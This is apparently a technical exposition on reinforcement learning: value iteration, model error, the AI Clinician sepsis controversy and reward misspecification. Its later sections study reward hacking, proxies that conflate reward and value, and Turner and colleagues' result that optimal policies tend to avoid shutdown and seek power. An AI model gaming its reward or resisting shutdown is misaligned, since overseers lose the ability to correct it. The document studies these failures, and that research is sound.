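It has three fixed points, at about 0.12, 4.24 and 9.95. The iteration converges to 0.12 from a start of zero and to 9.95 from a start of 5. At the lowest fixed point, continuing looks almost worthless, so the robot quits nearly half the time and does earn almost nothing as a result. Lowering the temperature can remove this low fixed point. At τ = 0.3, the only fixed point is close to 10.

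In *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*, Van Roy combines a Boltzmann operator with aggregation weighted by long-run frequency. A fixed point always exists in his setting, but he leaves open whether a natural learning algorithm converges to one.

A safer way to get a smooth operator is to use τ log Σ exp(q/τ), summed over the actions. Raising any q raises this quantity, and adding a constant to every q adds the same constant to it, so the resulting operator satisfies Blackwell's two conditions and is a contraction with factor γ. The quantity exceeds the true maximum by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. In the contract example, the operator's only fixed point is about 10.00.

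### Programs that learn from one another

Everything so far assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way, on average, from one day to the next, which is not true if the other participants are also learning.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. In the baseline, two identical firms with constant costs repeatedly choose prices at the same time, and demand depends on both prices. Each program's state is a record of recent prices, and its reward is its profit. The programs don't communicate and know nothing about the market in advance. Each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions, each run until behaviour stabilises.

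The programs typically arrived at prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. They also learned to support those prices. If one program undercut the other, a period of lower prices followed, and then both gradually returned to the higher level. The effect weakened with more competitors but was still substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the firms had different costs and when demand was random.

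A program facing a rival with a fixed policy would be solving an ordinary MDP, and the convergence theorem would apply. But while the rival is learning, the transition probabilities and rewards change, and so do the Bellman operator and its fixed point. Calvano and colleagues explain that nothing guarantees in advance that the programs will converge, or that they will have learned optimal policies if they do, so both can only be checked afterwards.

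Ding (2026) also notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that with several agents, "optimal" may mean an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In Shapley's games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the operator is still a contraction. But a pricing game can have many equilibria with different profits, so applying an operator repeatedly has no single value to converge to.

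High prices alone do not prove collusion, and economists still argue about whether results like these are genuine collusion or a by-product of how the programs learn. A small example shows how learning alone could produce high prices. Two sellers each charge a high or a low price. They earn 3 each if both charge high and 1 each if both charge low. If only one charges low, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Suppose both try low together, then high together, and then stop experimenting. Each has learned that high earns 3 and low earns 1, but not that undercutting earns 4. Both therefore charge high forever, even though neither threatens to punish the other for undercutting.

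Calvano and colleagues were aware of this problem. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output more than others did, although such programs cannot sustain real collusion. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined how their programs responded to undercutting as well as the prices they set. They found evidence that the programs punished undercutting, which makes their result harder to dismiss as a failure to learn.

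Another objection is that learning took hundreds of thousands of repetitions. At one price change per hour, 200,000 repetitions would take almost 23 years, and few markets stay the same that long. Prices began to rise much earlier, but Calvano and colleagues consider the time scale an open issue.

### Training language models

Chen and colleagues call reinforcement learning a cornerstone of fine-tuning large language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's preferences between answers, usually through a second system trained to predict those preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a math answer is correct.

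Writing an answer with a language model fits the definition of an MDP. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward often comes only at the end. If answers have at most N tokens, there is no need to discount. N rounds of value iteration give the exact V* from any starting guess, so the optimal values exist and are unique.

Nobody can compute the values this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The sample bounds given earlier do not help either, since they apply to tables and grow in proportion to the number of states.

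In practice, developers mostly use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. They sample answers, score them, and change the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe these methods as the de facto standard in a growing number of domains. Policy-gradient methods do not iterate T, so the contraction theorem does not establish whether or how fast they converge. The expected reward is generally not a concave function of the parameters, so repeatedly improving the policy may not lead to the best one. Chi and colleagues report that proofs of convergence to the best policy have begun to appear only recently and depend on the special structure of the problems.

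Even when gradient ascent on a policy's expected reward does reach the optimum, it can be very slow. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, and the policy gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so training starts about 250 times more slowly. A bad starting guess does not slow value iteration in this way.

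Many policy-gradient algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the value of the current policy, V^π. If the critic learns from its own estimates of later states, it approximately iterates T^π, which is a contraction when γ is below one. But because the critic is a neural network, its fitting step can undo the contraction, as in the example with w and 2w.

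## How far can the policy fall short when the transition model is wrong?

Even an exact V* gives the values of states in the model. If the real transition probabilities differ from the model's, a policy can be worth far less in use than the value computed by value iteration. Contraction also bounds this gap, but the bound depends on how wrong the model is.

### The simulation inequality

Fix a policy π that depends only on the current state. Let r and P be the rewards and transition probabilities in the world, and r̂ and P̂ those in the model. The policy is worth V in the world and V̂ in the model. Each value function satisfies its own Bellman equation. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting γ Σ P V̂, gives

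V(s) − V̂(s) = (r − r̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V̂(s′) + γ Σ P [V(s′) − V̂(s′)],

where all rewards and probabilities are those for the action π(s). The first term is the error in the reward. The second is γ times the error in the expected next value, using the model's own values for the next states. The third is γ times a weighted average of the gap itself, so its size is at most γ‖V − V̂‖. If α is the largest reward error and β the largest error in expected next value, then

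‖V − V̂‖ ≤ (α + γβ)/(1 − γ).

This result is often called the simulation lemma. If only the rewards are wrong, β is zero. For example, if fast driving earned the courier 1.9 instead of 2, the inequality would allow a gap of 0.1/0.1 = 1. The actual gap starting from the "working" state is smaller, at 0.69, because the courier earns nothing during repairs and so loses nothing then.

Errors in the transition probabilities can have a larger effect. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the model's values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ). Assigning probability δ to the wrong next states then changes the expected next value by at most δR/(1 − γ), and the policy's value by at most γδR/(1 − γ)². With R = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the change in the policy's value is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. Since no policy's value can exceed 200 at γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees almost nothing in that case.

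### A courier whose repairs are slow

In the courier's model, repair always takes one step. Suppose that in the world each step of repair succeeds with a probability of only 0.1, because the spare part is usually out of stock. For "always fast", the equations become

W = 2 + 0.9 × (0.5W + 0.5B) and B = 0.9 × (0.1W + 0.9B).

The solution is W = 5.94 and B = 2.81, compared with 13.79 and 12.41 in the model. "Always slow" is still worth 10 from "working", since a slow robot never breaks down. The model-optimal policy is therefore worth about 40% less than "always slow" from that state, although it was worth more in the model.

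The rewards are correct, so α = 0, and the only wrong probabilities are those for repair. From "broken", the expected next value is 13.79 under the model and 0.1 × 13.79 + 0.9 × 12.41 = 12.55 under the true probabilities. So β is 1.24, and the upper bound on the gap is 0.9 × 1.24/0.1 = 11.2. The actual gaps are 7.9 from "working" and 9.6 from "broken".

The bound is higher because it assumes the largest error occurs at every step. The gap is the sum of the errors that occur as the policy runs in the world, each discounted by when it occurs. A slow robot that starts in "working" encounters no errors, so its gap is zero. A model therefore has to be accurate for the states and actions that occur under the policy, which may not be the ones in the data. A firm that has always driven its robot slowly has no records of repairs, so it has no data to correct the model's one-step repair time.

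The convergence of value iteration doesn't reveal the error either. The values come within 0.01 of 13.79 and 12.41 by round 69, as before. With the correct probabilities, they would converge with the same guaranteed factor of 0.9, but to 10 and 4.74, and the greedy action would be "slow".

In the model, the model's optimal policy does at least as well as the truly optimal policy. The firm's loss from trusting the model is therefore at most the amount by which the model overestimates the first policy's value plus the amount by which it underestimates the second's. Starting from the state "working", the model overestimates the value of fast driving by 7.86 and values slow driving correctly. Fast driving is better by 3.79 in the model, so it is worse by 4.06 in reality.

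A wrong model can still lead to the right policy. In the model, each repair step succeeds with probability 1, but fast driving remains optimal as long as the true probability is above 0.39.

### Why the chosen policy tends to look too good

The courier's model happened to overestimate the value of the policy chosen with it. This kind of error is to be expected when a model is estimated from data.

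Suppose the estimated value of every policy is correct on average over repeated samples, and the planner picks the policy with the highest estimate. That estimate is at least as high as the one for the policy that is truly best, and the latter averages V*. The winning estimate therefore averages at least V*, while the true value of the chosen policy is never above V*. No single estimate has to be biased for this to happen, because the selection creates the bias. (Values computed from an estimated model are not exactly correct on average, but the tendency is the same.)

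Actions with little data cause the most trouble. Suppose a hospital's usual treatment has a survival rate of 80%, known from thousands of patients. Ten rarer treatments each have a true survival rate of 70%, and doctors have tried each on six patients. A rare treatment will look better than the usual one if at least five of its six patients survive, which has a probability of 42%. The probability that at least one of the ten looks better is 99.6%, so the planner would almost certainly recommend a worse treatment. With a hundred patients per rare treatment, that probability falls to about 9%.

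In sequential decisions, overestimating the value of one state also raises the estimated values of the states that lead to it, so the policy steers toward the states whose values are most overestimated. Solving the model more precisely does not help, because it only finds the highest estimate more reliably.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

Robust MDPs replace the single transition model with a set of possible ones and look for the policy with the best worst case. Let U(s, a) be the set of transition probabilities considered possible for action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator is

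(T V)(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

The earlier contraction proof still applies, because a minimum, like a maximum, cannot change by more than the largest change among its entries. This operator is therefore also a contraction with factor γ, and value iteration converges. The operator is that of a Shapley game in which the opponent sees the action and then picks the least favourable probabilities.

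The fixed point equals the best guaranteed value only if the set is "rectangular", meaning that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently. Suppose the courier robot has one of two motors, and the firm doesn't know which. With the first, fast driving causes a breakdown half the time and repair succeeds with probability 0.1 per step. With the second, fast driving causes a breakdown nine times out of ten, but repair takes one step. Always driving fast is worth 5.94 with the first motor and 11.05 with the second. The robust operator gives it a value of only 3.80, because it combines the second motor's frequent breakdowns with the first motor's slow repairs. If slow driving earned 0.5 per step, and so was worth 5, the robust policy would be to drive slowly, although driving fast is better with either motor. Without rectangularity, finding the policy with the best worst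 case is computationally hard in general.

In the original courier example, if the success probability of each repair step can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, the robust policy drives slowly and guarantees a value of 10 from "working", even if the probability changes from step to step. If repair turns out to take one step, the value of driving slowly is 3.79 lower than that of driving fast. If the range is 0.4 to 1, the robust policy drives fast and guarantees 10.11. The policy thus depends on the range, which somebody has to choose. A range that is too narrow leaves out the real danger, while one that is too wide can rule out every profitable action. The guarantee also doesn't cover possibilities outside the set, such as a slow robot that breaks down.

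A related approach keeps a single model but lowers the reward where data are scarce. If the penalty at every step is at least as large as the model's error there, every policy is worth at least as much in the world as in the penalised model. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate how common each combination of action and next state is in the data, and penalise combinations that are too rare. Their guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors in the estimated frequencies and rewards. It also assumes that the transition error is at most a constant times the penalty, plus a fixed remainder, and this is hard to check where there are no data. In their experiments, better detection of unfamiliar combinations generally led to better policies when the system's dynamics were stable, but conservative penalties based on poorer frequency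 estimates did better when the dynamics were uncertain.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors often have to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues treated these decisions as an MDP in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

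The researchers used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston, divided into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' measurements into 750 states. Five levels of fluid and five levels of vasopressor made 25 possible treatments. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death −100, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting the transitions in the records, leaving out any seen fewer than five times.

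They solved the model by policy iteration, which computes the value of a policy, switches to the greedy policy under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. In a finite discounted model this ends at an optimal policy, so the disagreement was over whether the policy would help patients, not over the computation.

The researchers built 500 such models and kept the one whose policy had the best lower confidence limit on held-out patients. Because this choice was itself a maximisation over noisy estimates, the chosen model needed a separate test, which they ran on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. The estimated value of its policy there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' actual treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the clinicians' 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients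 whose doses had been close to the recommended ones. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the policy's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", and called for prospective trials.

### Treatments that doctors had rarely tried

Leaving out the rarest transitions was meant as a safeguard. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, clinicians had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

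Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system and showed what can happen in such states. In one of them, most of the patients' measurements were normal. Clinicians most often gave a small amount of fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. The system recommended 848 millilitres of fluid plus a vasopressor, which only six patients had received. All six survived, but at the usual treatment's survival rate that would happen about 60% of the time, so it is very little evidence that the recommended treatment is better.

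A robust calculation would use a pessimistic survival rate for each of these two records. If the true survival rate were 61%, all six of six patients would still survive about one time in twenty. For at least 148 survivors out of 161, the corresponding rate is about 87%. A planner that compared these pessimistic rates would keep the usual treatment.

Other states had the same problem. In the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest, Ji and colleagues found an average of 6.4 observations of that treatment, compared with 154.5 of the most common one. The most common treatment included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the system recommended a vasopressor in 87. Together, the 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the transitions in the training data.

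The developers had also checked the transition model by simulating 2.5 million patient histories. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average length of the histories also matched well. But Ji and colleagues found that the distribution of lengths was wrong, with far too many histories ending early. The records stopped after 20 steps, and the model was built as if patients still in intensive care at that point had ended their stay. As a result, it gave even patients in critical condition a chance of leaving within hours.

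The developers' simulation also followed the clinicians' policy, so it could not show whether the model is accurate for treatments that clinicians rarely chose.

### Differences that the records hide

More data would reduce the problem of rare treatments, but would not remove hidden confounding. This occurs when something missing from the state affects both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that one of the 750 states contains equal numbers of mild and severe cases:

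| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without treatment | 10% | 60% |
| Deaths with treatment | 5% | 40% |
| Share that doctors treat | 10% | 90% |

Treatment helps both severely ill patients and less ill ones, but 36.5% of treated patients die, compared with 15% of untreated patients, because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with. If the transition model leaves out severity, the policy computed from it will withhold treatment. Adding a million records would make the model's estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

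One patient in the study by Ji and colleagues had advanced lung cancer, which the state did not include and which fluids and vasopressors could not have cured. He died within 90 days, but all five of the model's simulated histories from his starting state ended in survival.

The four-hour steps also hide information. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that a patient's blood pressure can fall sharply and recover with a vasopressor within a single step, so the averaged record may show a patient with normal blood pressure who received the drug. In their reply, the developers agreed that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data.

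### Scoring a policy on decisions that others made

Nobody had treated patients according to the new policy, so the developers had to estimate its value from records of clinicians' decisions. They used weighted importance sampling, in which each patient's outcome counts in proportion to the probability that the new policy would choose that patient's treatments, divided by the probability that clinicians would. To avoid weights of exactly zero, they assumed that the new policy takes its recommended treatment 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24. A single disagreement therefore makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would, before the division by the clinicians' probability. As a result, the estimate depends mainly on patients whose clinicians agreed with the new policy at nearly every step.

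Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 models, a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. They argued that the method largely ignores patients who died despite intensive treatment, so a policy can score well by differing from the clinicians in difficult cases. Their own version of the system also withheld treatment from a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours.

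The developers replied that the zero-drug score comes only from patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest, so it cannot be compared with the other scores. Their own policy gave more vasopressors than clinicians did, so a bias towards untreated patients could not explain its score. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used only a small fraction of the original data and a different model, and that one patient proves little. The objections to the replication are fair. But in explaining the zero-drug score, the developers concede that the method can rank a bad policy above the clinicians because of which patients it counts. Their policy's high use of vasopressors rules out only one way this could have favoured the AI Clinician.

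Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, repeated the evaluation with several statistical models of how physicians choose treatments. The results again suggested that both the AI Clinician and never treating anyone were better than the physicians, and never treating looked especially good. Importance sampling requires overlap, which means that physicians must sometimes have taken any action the new policy might take in the same situation. Since the true probabilities with which physicians choose treatments are unknown, Matsson and Johansson argue that judging such an estimate inherently requires a medical expert.

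The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is also weak evidence, because very sick patients may both die more often and need unusual doses. The developers noted that their comparison averaged doses over a patient's stay, so a litre too much followed by a litre too little counted as a match. They called the system a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

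The records may contain too little information about which treatment is better. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how severe their sepsis would be 6 to 18 hours later. Including the treatments patients received barely improved the predictions. This result is preliminary and concerns short-term severity, not survival, and better models might have made more use of the treatment data. But if it holds, a planner has little to learn from except noise and hidden differences between patients.

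### What clinicians did with the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed recommendations from a rebuilt AI Clinician to 24 intensive-care clinicians. They chose cases in which the system disagreed with common practice. The participants made the recommended choice 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation. Seven ignored the advice throughout. Twelve negotiated, for example by accepting the recommended vasopressor but changing the fluid. Three either accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of the advice.

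Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound or the patient's response to raising the legs. The system had no access to any of this. One doctor compared a recommended dose of 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her".

More recently, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a different sepsis model, which estimates the risk of death under twelve treatments from the outcomes of similar patients. They first scored it on the records of 6,928 patients. By weighted importance sampling, its advice was better overall than the clinicians' decisions. This advantage shrank significantly, and the estimates fell slightly below the clinicians' level, in two kinds of complex case where doctors might most want help: those with widely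 differing treatment options and those with abnormal readings in several organ systems.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex written cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated the possible treatments in advance. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and they would have done so only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the model's top recommendation. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. When the advice was poor, many moved to a similar but better treatment, and a few wrote that the advice had made them think harder.

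The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the experiment measured agreement with experts, not patients' survival. The experiment does suggest that a policy's value in use can be higher or lower than its value in the model, because the outcome also depends on how the people who receive the advice respond to it.

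## What if the reward leaves out something that matters?

Watching the courier robot for long enough would show how often it breaks down and how long repairs take, but not what the designers forgot to put in the rewards. The convergence proof does not show this either, because the rewards cancel in T V − T V′. The proof therefore holds for any bounded reward function, including the negative of the right one.

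If someone enters the courier's rewards with the wrong sign, slow driving earns −1, fast driving −2 and repair 0. Each round still reduces the largest error to at most 0.9 times its previous size, and the values converge to −10 for "working" and −9 for "broken". The greedy policy is then to drive slowly, which is the worst policy under the original rewards. An accuracy of 0.01 is guaranteed after 66 rounds, compared with 69 for the original rewards.

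### A harm that nobody recorded

Omissions are more common than wrong signs. Suppose each fast step does an expected harm h to bystanders, measured in the same units as the reward, and the table of rewards leaves it out. The true value W of always driving fast, starting from "working", then satisfies W = (2 − h) + 0.855W, which gives

W = (2 − h)/0.145.

Always driving slowly is worth 10, so it is better once h exceeds 0.55.

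| Harm per fast step | True value of always fast | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.79 | fast |
| 0.3 | 11.72 | fast |
| 0.55 | 10.00 | tie |
| 1 | 6.90 | slow |
| 3 | −6.90 | slow |

The model gives a value of 13.79 in every row. At h = 1, the model-optimal policy actually achieves 6.90, whereas a slow robot would have achieved 10. The simulation inequality applies here with a reward error of h, and it limits the gap between the policy's value in the model and in the world to 10h. But to use this bound, we have to know how large the omitted harm could be.

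In this example, optimising the stated reward better lowers the true value. The stated value rises steadily with the probability p of driving fast, but at h = 1 the true value falls from 10 at p = 0 to 8.16 at p = 0.5 and 6.90 at p = 1.

### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

A proxy is a stated reward that stands in for the intended objective. Optimising a proxy is called reward hacking when it leads to poor results by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that the first reward function gives π a lower value than π′ and the second gives π a higher value than π′. If there is no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can lower the true value.

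One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the stated reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, the stated and true rewards are an unhackable pair as long as the robot makes a definite choice for each room, because leaving out one of the three rooms can never reverse a ranking. If the stated reward counts only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are truly worth twice as much. Giving every room the same stated reward can also fail when some rooms matter more than others. Equal rewards are safe if the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the other two rooms would then earn more stated reward than cleaning only the kitchen, even though the kitchen is worth more than both together.

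None of the safe cases remain safe once the robot may randomise. If the stated reward leaves out only the kitchen, cleaning just the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a stated value of 0. Cleaning just the attic with probability 0.5 has a value of 0.5 under both rewards, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. Among all policies that depend only on the current state, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with the discounted frequency of each state and action as weights. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. For a given reward function, policies of equal value lie on the same plane,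 and the planes for different values are parallel. If the two functions' planes are tilted differently, then from any point with room to move in all directions, some step raises one value and lowers the other.

The courier's only free choice is p, and the example shows every possibility the theorem allows in that case. Below h = 0.55, the stated and true rewards rank all policies identically. At exactly 0.55, the true reward gives every policy the same value, and above 0.55 the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. In a model with more choices, an omission can change the ranking in many more ways.

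The theorem still holds even if we consider only policies whose stated value is within ε of the best, for any positive ε, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It does not hold for finite sets of policies. If a finite set contains at least two policies that behave differently, then every true reward has an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically nor treats them all as equal.

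The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts reversals of any size, including those that no training process would encounter. In their example, the stated reward for a dishwashing robot undervalues a policy that could have solved climate change, but the robot's failure to find that policy is no cause for concern. A hackable proxy can also be nearly harmless. If the stated reward is within 0.01 of the true one for every state and action, the optimal policy under it loses at most 0.2 at γ = 0.9. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on rankings alone, and how much harm follows is an empirical question. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and co-authors in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some cases, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed.

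Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to what designers worry about. Given a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition the less strict of the two.

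Suppose the courier's base policy is to drive fast 10% of the time, and h = 1. Over the steps this policy takes, weighted by the discount, the stated and true rewards have a correlation of 0.61. Despite that correlation, this is reward hacking, because under the true reward the base policy is worth 9.57 and the optimised policy only 6.90. At h = 0.3 there is no reward hacking, although the model still overstates the value of fast driving by about 2.

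### Treating means as ends

A reward can also go wrong by including too much. Designers often reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, and rewards learned from people's choices can include such steps by accident. For example, someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but care about health.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how badly this can turn out. In courier terms, the robot waits for an order, which arrives with probability ε at each step. It then holds the parcel, with a reward of −1 per step. It can keep holding the parcel or deliver it for a reward of M and go back to waiting. The aim is the highest average reward per step.

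Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the stated reward gives 5 for holding a parcel, because holding one is progress towards delivery. Completing deliveries then earns 105 per cycle, or 1.03 per step, while holding one parcel forever earns 5 per step. The optimal policy for the stated reward never delivers anything, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible. This happens whenever the stated reward for holding a parcel is above 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward for delivery.

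Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV*, with β above zero.

They prove that for any fixed degree of conflation β, however small, the optimal policy in this example has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. With the numbers above, mixing in about 2% of V* is sufficient.

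This is consistent with the result on potential-based shaping, where V* was a safe potential, because shaping adds only the change in V* from one step to the next. A robot that stands still with its parcel therefore gains nothing from shaping, whereas under conflation it collects V* itself at every step.

The second part of the argument concerns how a learned reward could come to contain V*. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and choose according to the reward now plus the value they expect later. A common learning method assumes that they consider only the reward now. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, this method learns V* plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the result is again a true average of −1 for any M above about 1.01. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour,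 the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

The theorem about slight conflation covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever highly rewarded states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unpleasant state is easy to remain in, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of r and V*. The use of average reward matters less, because value iteration converges to the same policy at γ = 0.99 with a stated reward of 5 for holding the parcel. Under the true reward, that policy is worth −100 from the moment the robot first holds a parcel, while delivering is worth 191.

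### How much information would a safe objective need?

An engineer who notices the parcel problem can fix it, as with most known cases of reward hacking. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask whether a designer could rule out every such problem in advance. Their "consequentialist" objectives reward outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. In their model, the designer chooses a proxy reward without knowing the details of the environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

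They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but safe. The second is the result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. This can be far worse, because the agent is competent enough to rearrange the world. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

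The main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain. It is easiest to follow in a special case that the paper works out. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, a share q of all outcomes is safe, and any given outcome turns out to be attainable with probability a. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with probability v, where v is above q, the proxy must contain at least

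(1/a) × [ v log(v/q) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

bits, with logarithms to base 2. The bracket measures how much information it takes to pick out safe outcomes when they are rare. The factor 1/a appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. Naming one safe outcome is useless if the agent cannot reach it, so the proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes highly that some attainable one comes out on top.

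Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Each outcome is a whole history of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and a sufficient list might need millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that the amount of information required is prohibitive.

That conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Let v be one half and a be one in a billion. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, the bracket is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. If safe outcomes are a thousand times rarer, the bracket rises only to about 9 bits. The minimum reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out takes almost as much information as writing it down in full.

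The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same reward, but learning about one group still gives no information about another. Marklund and colleagues argue that such grouping leaves the factor 1/a as large as before if similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances. They leave richer forms of generalisation to future work, though people's actual preferences have much structure of that kind. The result also does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the objective while the agent works, which Marklund and colleagues see as a promising way to avoid the problem.

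Another option is to limit the agent by requiring its policy to stay close to an uninformed one. Then, for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing no more than that much information and a degree of optimisation at which the agent does better than the uninformed baseline. This requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem gives no method for finding the right degree. Limits also help less when the proxy favours the wrong behaviour, as the courier's does at h = 1. In that case, every increase in the probability of fast driving does harm, and a limit only keeps the harm small.

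### Do optimal policies keep their options open?

The results so far concern particular flaws in a reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what optimal policies have in common across many rewards in the same environment.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or drive to one of two parking spaces and stay there. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. If the robot maximises its average reward, switching off is optimal only when it earns 3, which happens in two of the six. With 99 parking spaces and 100 different rewards, switching off would be optimal in one of every hundred assignments.

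The general result compares two actions, a and a′. Suppose the futures available after a include a copy of those available after a′, once one relabels the states, and the robot can reach the states on either side only by taking the corresponding action first. Then, for every discount factor and starting reward function, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make a optimal as make a′ optimal. The proof takes each rearrangement that makes a′ strictly better and swaps the rewards of the matching states, which makes a strictly better. Different rearrangements remain different after the swap.

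The symmetry condition is demanding, but for average reward, Turner and colleagues need only compare the sets of places where the agent can end up. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They define power as the average, over many reward functions, of the optimal value a state offers, after removing the state's own reward and rescaling. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. A state where the robot can stay, or move to one other place and stay there, has a power of 2/3. The definition of power does not guarantee that optimal policies seek it. In one of their small environments, the route to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal twice as often as the route to a state with a power of 3/4.

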